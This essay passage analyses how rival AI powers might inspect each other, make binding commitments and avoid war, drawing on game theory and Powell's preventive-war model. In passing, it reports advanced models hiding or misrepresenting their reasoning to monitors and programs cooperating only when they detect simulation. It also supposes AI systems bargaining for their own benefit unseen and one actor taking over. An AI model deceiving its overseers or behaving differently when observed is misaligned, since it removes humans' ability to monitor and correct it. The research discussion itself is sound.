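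AI agents that bargain for human principals raise a further problem, because they know only what their principals have told them. A government that wanted to bluff could give its negotiator false figures for its drones and missiles, and the other side's inspectors would find an agent that honestly believed those figures. Inspecting an agent's mind therefore reveals a country's strength only if somebody has also inspected the country.

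Then B has to understand what it has been given. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs are short and have explicit rules. A modern AI model consists largely of *weights*, a huge set of numbers adjusted during training, and none of them is a rule for what the model will do if its owner starts to lose a war. Goldstein notes that a trained system's plans emerge from a search for whatever earns reward, so its designers have little insight into how it will pursue its goals. Clifton raises the possibility that the limits are fundamental, with no quicker way to learn how willing a complex AI civilisation is to fight than to use a lot of computing power to simulate what it would do.

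Simulation can mislead if a program can tell that it is being simulated, because it might cooperate then and cheat in the real interaction. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore had to hide from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it was running. Real developers already face a similar problem. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models at leading AI companies sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. If a company with full access to its own model has this trouble, a rival with a borrowed copy will probably have more. Better AI inspectors could change that, but better AI systems would also be better at fooling inspectors, and there is no good reason yet to expect either inspection or deception to win out.

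Clifton suggests that early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they can make themselves transparent or scrutinise their opponents. Even a system that knew how to build a more transparent successor might delay doing so if a rival would use the time to get ahead. AI powers could therefore lack a way to prove their strength when they most need one.

### When more information makes things worse

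Clifton doubts that imperfect inspection is better than none. Even if perfect disclosure would remove a cause of war, small improvements in disclosure could make war more likely, as a change to the earlier example shows.

Suppose B initially thinks A is strong with probability 0.75. That is above two-thirds, so B makes the safe offer and there is no war. Now suppose B receives an intelligence report that is right 70 percent of the time, whichever type A is. After a report of "strong", B still makes the safe offer. After a report of "weak", B's estimate that A is strong falls to about 0.56, and B gambles on the low offer. A strong A is wrongly reported as weak 30 percent of the time, so the overall chance of war rises from zero to 22.5 percent (0.75 times 0.3). If the report were 90 percent reliable, the chance of war would be 7.5 percent. It would be zero if the report were perfect, and also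 if the report were right only 55 percent of the time, because B would then make the safe offer after either report.

B is still right to use the report, since it does better on average. But a moderately good report can make B confident enough to bargain hard while still being wrong often enough that B sometimes does so with a strong opponent. Better monitoring of a rival's AI could have this effect if it remained only moderately accurate. In other cases a moderately good report makes war less likely, so governments shouldn't conclude that ignorance is safer. With even odds at the start, as in the original example, a report that was right 70 percent of the time would cut the chance of war from 50 percent to 15 percent.

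Who receives the information also matters. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure. If neither knows where it is, each expects half of it. If only the defender finds out, the defender's expected share rises to three-quarters, but if both find out, it falls back to half. In another of the paper's games, revealing selected facts helps the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker, while revealing everything does not achieve this. These are games of pure conflict in which neither side can gain from peace, so they are a poor model of a whole negotiation, but they fit the part that concerns weak points rather well. They suggest that publishing everything would be a bad substitute for conditional disclosure.

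### How well outsiders can judge AI strength today

AI powers that cannot inspect each other have to estimate each other's strength. Goldstein argues that this is unusually hard. Developers measure AI systems with *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks, but nobody knows how to turn a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a war. Systems can also behave unexpectedly in conditions that people haven't tested. This uncertainty makes it easier to bluff.

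Goldstein considers the objection that humans and AI might find the odds of a war between them equally hard to judge. They could then still reach a deal, because two sides that are unsure in the same way can agree that the odds are about even. He answers that people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently. That worry is weaker between two AI powers with similar systems, but each would still know more about its own system than about its rival's.

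Most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, which makes it hard to compare models over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a statistical method for putting many benchmarks on one scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. But someone still has to test each model, and outsiders cannot test the strongest ones. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic later published a chart showing three such models, the latest well ahead of its best public model.

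Physical evidence is easier to collect but easy to misread. Satellite photographs show where data centres are and help analysts estimate their capacity, but they do not show which algorithms the machines are running. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the computation behind the company's models. Most of the models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An analyst who counted a rival's chips but overestimated the computation needed for a leading model would therefore underrate the rival.

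The type of computation matters as well as the amount. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* warns that a single compute total can understate what a model can do, because training it to reason has yielded much more ability per operation than ordinary training on text. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer concluded that McCandlish's figure was bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might be enough. A reply noted that the figure covers only "most" models, so the very strongest may have used more.

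AI companies could publish a measure of their progress instead. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stage of training by trial and error. He proposed that companies use it, with other measurements, to set common limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic with the company's own figures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. oaoage's *開発の歩みを測る物差しに、事前学習の損失だけでは足りない* (2026), a Japanese summary of his argument, explains that a company can change its measured loss by changing how it organises training or formats the test. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns in the later stage. Three successive versions of Claude had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's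 index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's o3, which should make it the better model, but it scored 137 to o3's 149.

Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels. Kaplan and Pachocki both want to slow the race, yet they still struggle to find a number everybody can trust. Hostile governments would have much stronger reasons to manipulate such a number.

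The nearest thing to conditional disclosure so far is an inspection of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR studied private data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions about risk but, much as with the secure box, keeps the company's secrets private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers.

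METR's verdict was not very precise. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. The inspectors and the company also interpreted it slightly differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but judges it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Real parties can evidently disagree even when they have the same information, though perfectly rational ones would not.

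The inspection also showed how much a careful public statement can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company said research had sped up by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. A rival that read only the public version would have been too confident that the speed-up was below 2.

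Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Neutral evaluators may satisfy companies that share a legal system, but a government facing a hostile power would probably want to send its own inspectors, whom the other side would be most afraid to admit.

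## Binding promises between AI agents, and how they can collide

Conditional disclosure works only if B can make a promise that it cannot later break, and states are bad at this. A government that signs a disarmament treaty can leave it, and so can the next government, because no court can enforce a treaty against a great power. This creates a *commitment problem*, in which a deal better for both sides than war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Two rivals might both like to halve their armed forces, but whichever disarms first would have to trust the other not to attack.

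*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the problem to the lack of an enforcer. People inside a country can rely on contracts because the state punishes whoever breaks them. Separate states have occasionally created a shared enforcer, as the American states did when they gave a federal government control of armed force, but rival great powers have never trusted a world institution with enough force to bind them. States can write conditional promises into law, but a parliament can repeal its own laws. For example, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) suggests that countries negotiating over the climate might write bills that bind them only if other countries' bills have suitable terms.

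A computer program might do better, because its code settles in advance what it will do, and others can read the code. If A hands a decision to a program and can no longer interfere, B can check the program instead of having to trust A's intentions.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose two AI powers are in an arms race of the kind that worried Bostrom, and each must decide whether to build a weapon. If neither builds it, each gets a payoff of 2. If both build it, each gets 1. If only one does, the builder gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each side gets 1 more by building than by holding back, whatever the other does, so both build and end up with 1 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which holding back is "cooperating" and building is "defecting".

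*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's text before it decides. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both cooperate and get 2. If A submits anything else, the texts differ, B's program defects, and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. Cooperation here doesn't require repeated dealings or the threat of later punishment.

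Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, similar to DiGiovanni and Clifton's but for games without private information. In any such game, programs that punish whoever deviates can make almost any outcome stable, as long as each player gets at least what the others cannot stop it from getting. For example, if two powers are dividing a territory, either an even split or a very lopsided one can be stable.

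*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that exact matching is fragile, since adding even a comment to one program makes the other defect. A world of such programs might split into hostile groups whose members cooperate only with each other.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) fixed this with programs that search for proofs. Its FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the axioms it uses are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

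Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, which is less obvious because each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose one can prove that *if* a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb's theorem says that one can then prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate. The statement is therefore true if it has a proof, so by Löb's theorem it does have one. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

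This works even if the two programs use different programming languages or reason from somewhat different axioms. Barasz and colleagues consider it a defect that FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could get 3 by defecting. Their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates. A power that promised never to fight, whatever others did, would invite exploitation by agents like PrudentBot.

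Real machines cannot search every possible proof, but Barasz and colleagues note that searching up to a large enough length is sufficient. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept and reports that researchers have since formalised such games in the proof checker Lean, with an automated system that writes the proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. Programs can also simulate each other instead of looking for proofs, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's do. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld developed a version of this approach that does not need identical code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's can unless they share a source of random numbers.

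Conditional disclosure still faces two obstacles. Trained AI models are much harder to read than these short programs, and a government may overrule its agent's decision. An AI system with its own goals has no principal to overrule it, but it may be able to rewrite itself.

### Giving the promise some force

Two AI systems, A and B, could get round this by building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". If A bargained for 60 percent of some resource, the successor would aim to give A 60 percent. Once the successor has taken over the means to break the treaty, it no longer matters whether A or B would like to break it. The handover is the dangerous part, since each side might secretly sabotage the successor's training or keep some forces back. They could reduce the risk by transferring power in small steps, so that neither is ever at the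 other's mercy.

They could also hold the successor's weights in joint custody. For example, the system might accept changes only when both powers supply a key, so that neither could secretly rewrite it. But it should not need both keys to keep running, or a power that wanted to cheat could first switch it off by withholding its key.

*Freeing Thucydides* takes the idea of binding promises furthest, by having an AI system control the weapons. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger that a declining power will attack a rising one while it still can. The essay credits Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, with the idea that AI could end such traps. States would give up their military power in exchange for the best terms they could negotiate, and the AI system would follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee. People would not need to understand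 how their AI systems had worked out the deal, as long as the systems could do it and people trusted them.

The essay considers several reasons why this might fail. Governments might forbid their AI systems to bargain, but leaders could then negotiate directly or use other systems. The parties might have incompatible goals, but they should still prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a damaging fight. An agent that values the other side's losses for their own sake would be an exception, but the essay dismisses this case as contrived. Clifton also thinks pure spite is unlikely, but suggests that milder forms could arise if developers trained AI systems by rewarding them for doing better than their opponents. Even mild spite makes war seem less bad and so narrows the bargaining range.

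Verification is a bigger difficulty, because the parties must also check whatever method they use to check the enforcer. *Freeing Thucydides* replies that they need only enough assurance to make the deal better than the alternative. Suppose war is worth $30 to A, as in Fearon's $100 example, and a treaty would give A $50, but B may have sabotaged the enforcer so that A gets nothing. A should still sign if it thinks the chance of sabotage is below 40 percent. If machines cut the cost of war to $2 a side, war is worth $48 to A, and the limit falls to 4 percent. Rough verification may therefore be enough to prevent a ruinous war but not a cheap one.

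The essay also doesn't treat human trust as much of an obstacle. It predicts that by the time such a deal is possible, leaders will rely on AI systems to run much of the economy and the armed forces, and that the same systems will explain why the deal is worth taking. I find it plausible that leaders would trust this advice, but I'm less sure they would be right to. A leader who depends on AI systems for advice would struggle to find out that those systems had bargained for their own benefit.

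A commenter on *Freeing Thucydides* suggested that as the stakes rise, the powers may find the risk of losing intolerable and fight before they reach a deal. The essay says that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but that higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate. The commenter wanted a reason to think that AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the danger of one actor taking everything. The essay gives no such reason, and it acknowledges that one actor may gain a decisive advantage while the others are still working out how to make a deal.

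### Whether this is still a multipolar world

*Freeing Thucydides* accepts that its enforcer would be a singleton that holds all the hard power in the world, faces no rivals and never dies. On this view, a multipolar AI world is temporary and ends either because one actor outgrows the rest or because they all agree to disarm. Yudkowsky also thought such a world would be unlikely to last, but he expected it to end in a takeover.

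Anyone who relies on an enforcer to defend a multipolar AI world can therefore no longer claim that many powers could live in peace indefinitely without a single authority. They can still argue that the powers might avoid ruinous war by negotiating to establish such an authority.

A singleton formed by negotiation would still differ from one formed by conquest. If a tenth of the negotiating powers cared about humanity, they could bargain for some protection for people, whereas a single unfriendly victor would offer none. This preserves some of what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hoped to gain from having many AI systems. But the terms would reflect how strong each party was when it signed, and they might last forever. The essay warns that if the AI systems were loyal to political leaders personally, those leaders could permanently take everything from everyone else. It also predicts that small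 agreements would quickly lead to larger ones. If these agreements went wrong, no outside power could correct them, which was Bostrom's worry about a bad singleton.

With programs like FairBot, each power could instead keep its weapons and bind only its own systems. This is much closer to what the optimists set out to defend. But a power that keeps its weapons may also be able to remove the program that restrains it, and the surest way to prevent that is to give someone else control of the weapons. The difference between the two arrangements is partly one of degree, because Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a shared code that everyone enforces. A permanent set of promises that no power could escape might qualify, even if there were no ruler and each power still ran its own affairs.

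### When two promises clash

Even promises that bind perfectly can start a war. Suppose an AI agent, Alice, has bound itself to accept no less than 50 percent of a contested resource, and another, Bob, has bound itself to demand 70 percent. Together they demand 120 percent. If each has also bound itself to fight when talks fail, they must fight, even though both would now prefer almost any compromise.

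This can happen even if neither side is foolish. In the earlier dispute over $100, where war is worth $30 to each side, suppose each can lock in a demand for either $60 or $40 before seeing the other's choice. If one demands $60 and the other $40, they get what they asked for. If both demand $40, they split the remaining $20 and get $50 each. If both demand $60, they fight. A side therefore does better to demand $60 if it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to do the same. If each puts that chance at 40 percent, both demand $60, and each ends up with $30. Cheaper war makes this more likely. If war costs each side $15 instead of $20, a side does better to demand $60 as long as it puts the chance below two-thirds.

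Now suppose B can see A's demand before making its own. If A has locked in $60, B does best to ask for $40, because fighting would bring it only $30. Each side therefore gains by committing first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and do not care whether their present options result from past malice. A bully who has locked in a demand can count on such an agent to give way. Kokotajlo warns that these agents will want to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results, because they may bind themselves before they have thought carefully or know much about each other.

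Even a short delay in verifying binding promises can let them collide. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has too.

Each agent could promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands clashed. But if A's rival knew that A had made this promise, it could safely demand more, since A would back down. A may therefore prefer a demand that it cannot withdraw, even when it could make a conditional promise instead.

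Threats have a similar problem. Suppose A could wreck B's data centre, which would cost B $50 and A $5, and demands $20 to leave it alone. If A is free to change its mind, B can ignore the threat, because A would lose $5 by carrying it out and gain nothing. If A has bound itself to strike unless B pays, B is better off paying. But B may have bound itself never to pay, without A knowing. With these numbers, A expects to profit from making the threat if it thinks the chance that B will pay is more than one in five. If the true chance is one in four, A profits on average even though it has to carry out three in every four threats. Clifton warns that making commitments more credible could increase the total damage for this reason.

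### Bargaining without an equilibrium

DiGiovanni's model is meant to describe how AI agents might get into such clashes and what they could do beforehand. In an early phase, each agent can bind itself partly or completely, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's promises, or spend time thinking and developing new abilities. An agent might partly bind itself by committing to follow a particular theory of rational choice, or to hand later decisions to a successor with certain values. Bargaining begins once each agent knows exactly which program the other has committed to. Each then reports its demands and what it will do if they cannot agree.

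In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. Like PrudentBot, it exploits weak opponents, but it ends up fighting if Bob's program is committed to demanding 70 percent.

An agent can defend itself against early demands by closing a communication channel. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated conditional program but cannot yet bind herself to it. Bob might first commit to a high demand, hoping she will adjust to it. If she stops listening, and Bob knows this, his early demand cannot influence her. But Bob can also stop listening to Alice, and then both may choose their final programs without knowing the other's, so the programs may conflict.

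The model differs from Tennenholtz's mainly because it doesn't assume that the players reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. A program equilibrium is one kind of Nash equilibrium. In the $100 example, A demanding $60 and B $40 is one equilibrium, and A demanding $40 and B $60 is another. If each side plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both demand $60 and they fight. Knowing that peaceful equilibria exist helps only if the two sides expect the same one, and DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that advanced AI systems will.

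DiGiovanni also assumes, for simplicity, that all commitments are fully credible, that neither side has private information and that only two agents are involved. These assumptions rule out two of the usual explanations for war, hidden strength and promises that nobody believes, yet the agents can still end up fighting. Clifton likewise says that neither better disclosure nor stronger promises will solve the problem of incompatible commitments. Anyone who hopes that AI will remove the causes of war that Fearon identified therefore has to deal with incompatible commitments as well.

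### Making a clash less costly

If two agents cannot agree on a fair division, they might at least agree to make their failures less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, studied people who each send a representative to play a game for them. They asked whether the people could jointly change their instructions so that everybody was certain to do at least as well as before, however the representatives would have played. They called such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*. (A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.)

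The obvious candidate is a lottery. If A and B would otherwise go to war over a territory, they could instruct their agents to draw lots instead, with the same odds as the war. In the $100 example, two clashing demands would then be worth $50 to each side instead of $30. But this changes how the agents bargain. A side that used to settle for $40 because it feared a war would no longer have a reason to, since the worst outcome is now a lottery worth $50. If A had expected B to back down and leave it with $60, A would lose by agreeing to the lottery. For the improvement to be safe, a clash must remain as unattractive, compared with the other outcomes, as it was before.

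*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a way to do this with help from an outsider. In the $100 example, the two sides bind themselves in advance so that if both demand $60, they will divide the $100 peacefully instead of fighting and give $40 of it to the outsider. This leaves each with $30, the same as war would have. The outsider pays in advance for the right to this money. If it thinks there is a one in four chance of a clash, the right is worth $10 to it, and A and B can split that price.

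Each side is now $5 better off whatever happens, so neither has any new reason to demand more or less. A clash no longer destroys anything. The two sides don't have to agree on what division would be fair or how likely they were to fight.

The scheme requires an outsider with no influence on how A and B bargain. In a multipolar AI world, the outsider might well be another AI power, and it would make $40 by provoking a quarrel. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that two pairs of players could instead exchange these rights with each other, but each pair would then profit from a clash in the other. The scheme also requires both sides to hand over the money after a clash, so it depends on the same ability to make binding promises that caused the danger.

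Without an outsider, the players have fewer options. The $100 example has no safe improvement based only on payments between A and B, because every peaceful outcome already uses the whole $100. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common, but also tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments can create a new bargaining problem over who gets the gain.

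DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial answer to this problem. In their scheme, each side submits a *renegotiation program*, which contains the program it would otherwise have used. If the original programs would lead to a wasteful outcome, each renegotiation program outputs a set of better outcomes that its side would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs select an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the original programs run and produce the wasteful outcome.

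They prove that, under certain assumptions, each side will be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. Each side's minimum is the lowest payoff it gets in any *efficient* outcome, meaning one where no side could do better without another doing worse. A side loses nothing by being willing to fall back this far, because it doesn't have to make any concession that the other side could use to get a better deal.

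If every efficient outcome in the $100 example gives each side between $40 and $60, the guarantee is worth $40 to each, compared with $30 from war. But if the sides could divide the money in any way, the worst efficient outcome for a side would give it nothing, so the guarantee would be worth less to it than the $30 it expects from fighting. The theorem is most useful when war would be worse than complete surrender. That may be true of the most destructive wars, such as one that ends with someone setting off a doomsday device, but not of the ordinary wars in Fearon's model.

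The assumptions are demanding too. Each side must be able to read the other's program and confirm that it renegotiates as promised. Each must also be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists further open questions, including what happens if one side commits first. It also worries that agents will make higher initial demands if they expect a safe improvement to protect them from the consequences. Others might then refuse to take part unless they could be sure that no one had raised their demands this way.

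The group has also studied a version designed for threats. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. B gives its AI agent a *surrogate goal*, so that the agent responds to a threat of something harmless exactly as it would to a threat against what B really values. In Clifton's example, the harmless threat is to simulate clouds. If A would rather simulate clouds than wreck the data centre, A does better to threaten the simulation, since B's agent is just as likely to give in. If the agent refuses, A simulates some clouds and the data centre survives. B remains as vulnerable to extortion as before, but failed extortion no longer does any damage. This works only if A believes that B's agent really cares about the clouds, and the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks it may work only if B adopts the goal before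 making any other bargaining commitments.

Some safe improvements may not need agents that can read each other's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check by watching what a player does, such as a promise to disarm, which rules out certain actions. States are more used to promises of this kind. But if a rival can see that a promise has been broken only after an attack has begun, the promise gives it little reassurance unless somebody can punish the attacker.

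### Which abilities arrive first

All these remedies assume that AI systems can bind themselves before they get into a serious conflict. Clifton's doubt about whether early systems could make themselves transparent in time applies here too. To make a binding promise, a system may have to design a complete successor, rewrite itself or understand its own thinking well enough to foresee its future quarrels. Until AI systems can do such things, they may be little better than human governments at making binding promises.

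Some kinds of commitment may also become possible before others. To lock in a demand for 60 percent, A needs only an agent that will not back down and a way to show this to B. A conditional commitment, such as FairBot's, also requires A's agent to work out what B's agent will do. If rigid commitments are easier, AI systems could for a time be able to trap themselves but not yet be able to use the conditional commitments that would get them out. Clifton warns that a small improvement here, as with inspection, could make conflict worse.

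The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks it likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, that advanced AI systems would use safe improvements without being told to. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of background. People could also accidentally prevent AI systems from using safe improvements. For example, a developer might adopt the sensible-sounding safety rule that its AI may not change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everybody who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, however much damage that would prevent.

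*Freeing Thucydides* puts less emphasis on ability. It suggests that a billion AI systems of merely human intelligence might be enough to hold the weapons and keep the peace, if they were saintly and the alternatives were terrible. The difficulty would then be trustworthiness rather than intelligence, and rival governments would still have to agree that the systems were saintly.

Developers could deal with threats and mistaken commitments by keeping humans in the loop or limiting their systems' power to commit, two of the options listed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. An official who could cancel an AI agent's demand for 60 percent might prevent a pointless war. But the official could also cancel the agent's promise not to attack, so a rival who knew this would have less reason to believe the promise.

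## Rapid shifts in power and preventive war

A promise is hardest to believe when the side making it is about to become much stronger. Suppose A is weak this year and will be strong next year. B could attack now, and A would gladly make concessions to prevent that. But A can only concede so much at once, so some of the concessions have to come later, when A has less reason to make them. If B expects A to stop making them, it may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. A *preventive war* is one that a side starts because it expects to be weaker later. It can happen even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is and will become. Wei Dai raised the same problem when he asked Barnett about people who make a deal with AI systems that keep getting stronger.

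### How large a shift leads to war

The political scientist Robert Powell derived an exact condition for this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In his model, two sides divide a pie of size 1 in every period, forever. Both value a pie next period at δ times a pie today, where δ (the *discount factor*) is below 1. If δ is 0.9, the whole stream of pies is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 pies today. Either side can go to war. The winner takes all the pies from then on, but war destroys a fraction d of each one.

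Let V be the value of the whole stream, let a and b be what A and B could expect from fighting now, and let a′ be what A could expect from fighting next period, when it is stronger. To buy peace, A can give B the whole of today's pie. It can also promise B part of the future, but B won't believe a promise that leaves A with less than a′, because A could then do better by fighting. So B can get at most 1 + δ(V − a′) by waiting, which equals V − δa′. It does better to fight if b is larger than that. Rearranging gives Powell's condition for war:

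δa′ − a > V − (a + b)

The left side measures how much A's power grows in one period. The right side is what peace saves, which is the total to be divided minus what A and its rival could together expect from fighting. Bargaining fails when A's power grows by more than peace saves.

Suppose δ is 0.9, war destroys 20 percent, and A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.7 after one period and then stay there. Fighting now gives B 0.7 × 0.8 × 10, or 5.6. Next period A could also get 5.6 by fighting, so B can get at most 10 − 0.9 × 5.6, or 4.96, by waiting. B therefore attacks. If A could commit to a division in advance, any that gave B between 5.6 and 7.6 would be better for both sides than war. If war destroyed 40 percent instead, fighting would give B only 4.2, while waiting could give it as much as 6.22, so a deal would be possible even though A's chance of winning would rise by the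 same amount.

When both sides are very patient (δ close to 1), the condition becomes D(1 − d) > d, where D is the rise in A's chance of winning. The table shows how large D must be.

| Share of the stake that war destroys | Rise in A's chance of winning that leads B to attack |
|---|---|
| 2% | more than 2 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 30% | more than 43 points |
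| 40% | more than 67 points |
| 50% | no possible rise is enough |

If war destroys half of everything, as in the last row, even a side that is certain to win gets no more than half by fighting. The two sides could agree to split every pie equally, and neither would ever gain by going to war, however much power shifted. The first row is worrying for anyone who expects machines to make war less destructive, because a very small shift in power would then be enough to cause one.

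Powell's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary, so a slower shift can still lead to war. In the example in which war destroys 20 percent, A's chance of winning might instead rise to 0.5 after one period and to 0.7 after two. Neither step is large enough to meet the condition. But if B waits, it can get at most today's pie, the next pie (worth 0.9) and whatever A leaves it after that (worth 3.56), a total of 5.46. Fighting now still gives it 5.6, so it attacks. If A took three periods to reach 0.7, B could get up to 5.92 by waiting, and peace would be possible.

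A slow shift helps because B can collect concessions in the meantime. Those concessions count for less if the two sides care a lot about the distant future. A power that thought it was competing for the next thousand years might care a lot about how strong its rival would eventually become, but hardly care how long that took.

### First strikes, concessions and prizes that cannot be shared

A first-strike advantage is dangerous for much the same reason. Suppose A and B are equally strong, but whichever attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning. If war destroys 20 percent of the stake, each side can expect to get 52 percent of the original stake (0.65 × 0.8) by attacking first, and no division gives both of them that much. If the attacker's chance of winning were only 60 percent, each would expect 48 percent, and both would do better with an even split.

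More generally, suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, and being attacked lowers it by f. No division is stable if 2f(1 − d) > d. This is Powell's condition for patient sides with 2f in place of D, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first and so lets power shift against it by 2f.

Concessions can also shift power. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967, which were sources of military strength as well as things to bargain over. Fearon showed that a state need not fight to keep things of this kind, even though each concession can lead to another, if small concessions shift power only slightly. The stronger side can then take a little at a time, and the weaker side never does better by fighting than by giving up the next piece. War becomes a danger when one concession causes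 a large jump in power. In Powell's version, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), which gives the same thresholds as the table.

A government that gave a rival advanced chips or the weights of a leading AI model could be weaker in every later negotiation. It could hand over chips in small batches and stop if the rival misbehaved. Doing this with the weights would be much harder, because a rival that has copied the whole model can't be made to give it up.

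Powell also thinks that disputes over indivisible stakes, which only one side can have, are really commitment problems. Control of the whole future might seem to be such a stake. Both sides would do better to draw lots, with the same chances of winning as in a war, than to fight. They don't, because whoever lost the draw could still go to war. AI agents would solve this problem if they could bind themselves to accept the result.

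AI powers might still go to war even if they could show each other their strength. In the usual models of hidden strength, the sides would settle if they knew everything. Powell thinks this gives an odd account of the 1930s. Britain and France did not know how much Hitler wanted, and they made larger and larger concessions, hoping to satisfy him. But as Britain learned more, it became more certain that it was unwilling to give him what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

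Better information can even cause a preventive war. In the example above, B attacks because it knows that A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.7. If A had kept its progress secret, B might not have attacked.

### When peace costs too much

Most models of war ignore the cost of staying armed. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate that rival. Suppose deterrence takes a third of a state's income, leaving it with 67 percent. If the state has a 90 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of its income, and would need no army afterwards, it can expect to keep 72 percent by fighting. An AI race that took a growing share of both sides' income could create the same incentive to fight.

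President Eisenhower seems to have considered preventive war in 1953. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying far enough ahead to deter a Soviet attack might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, its leaders would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". The United States never started such a war, and the Soviet Union went on to build a large nuclear force.

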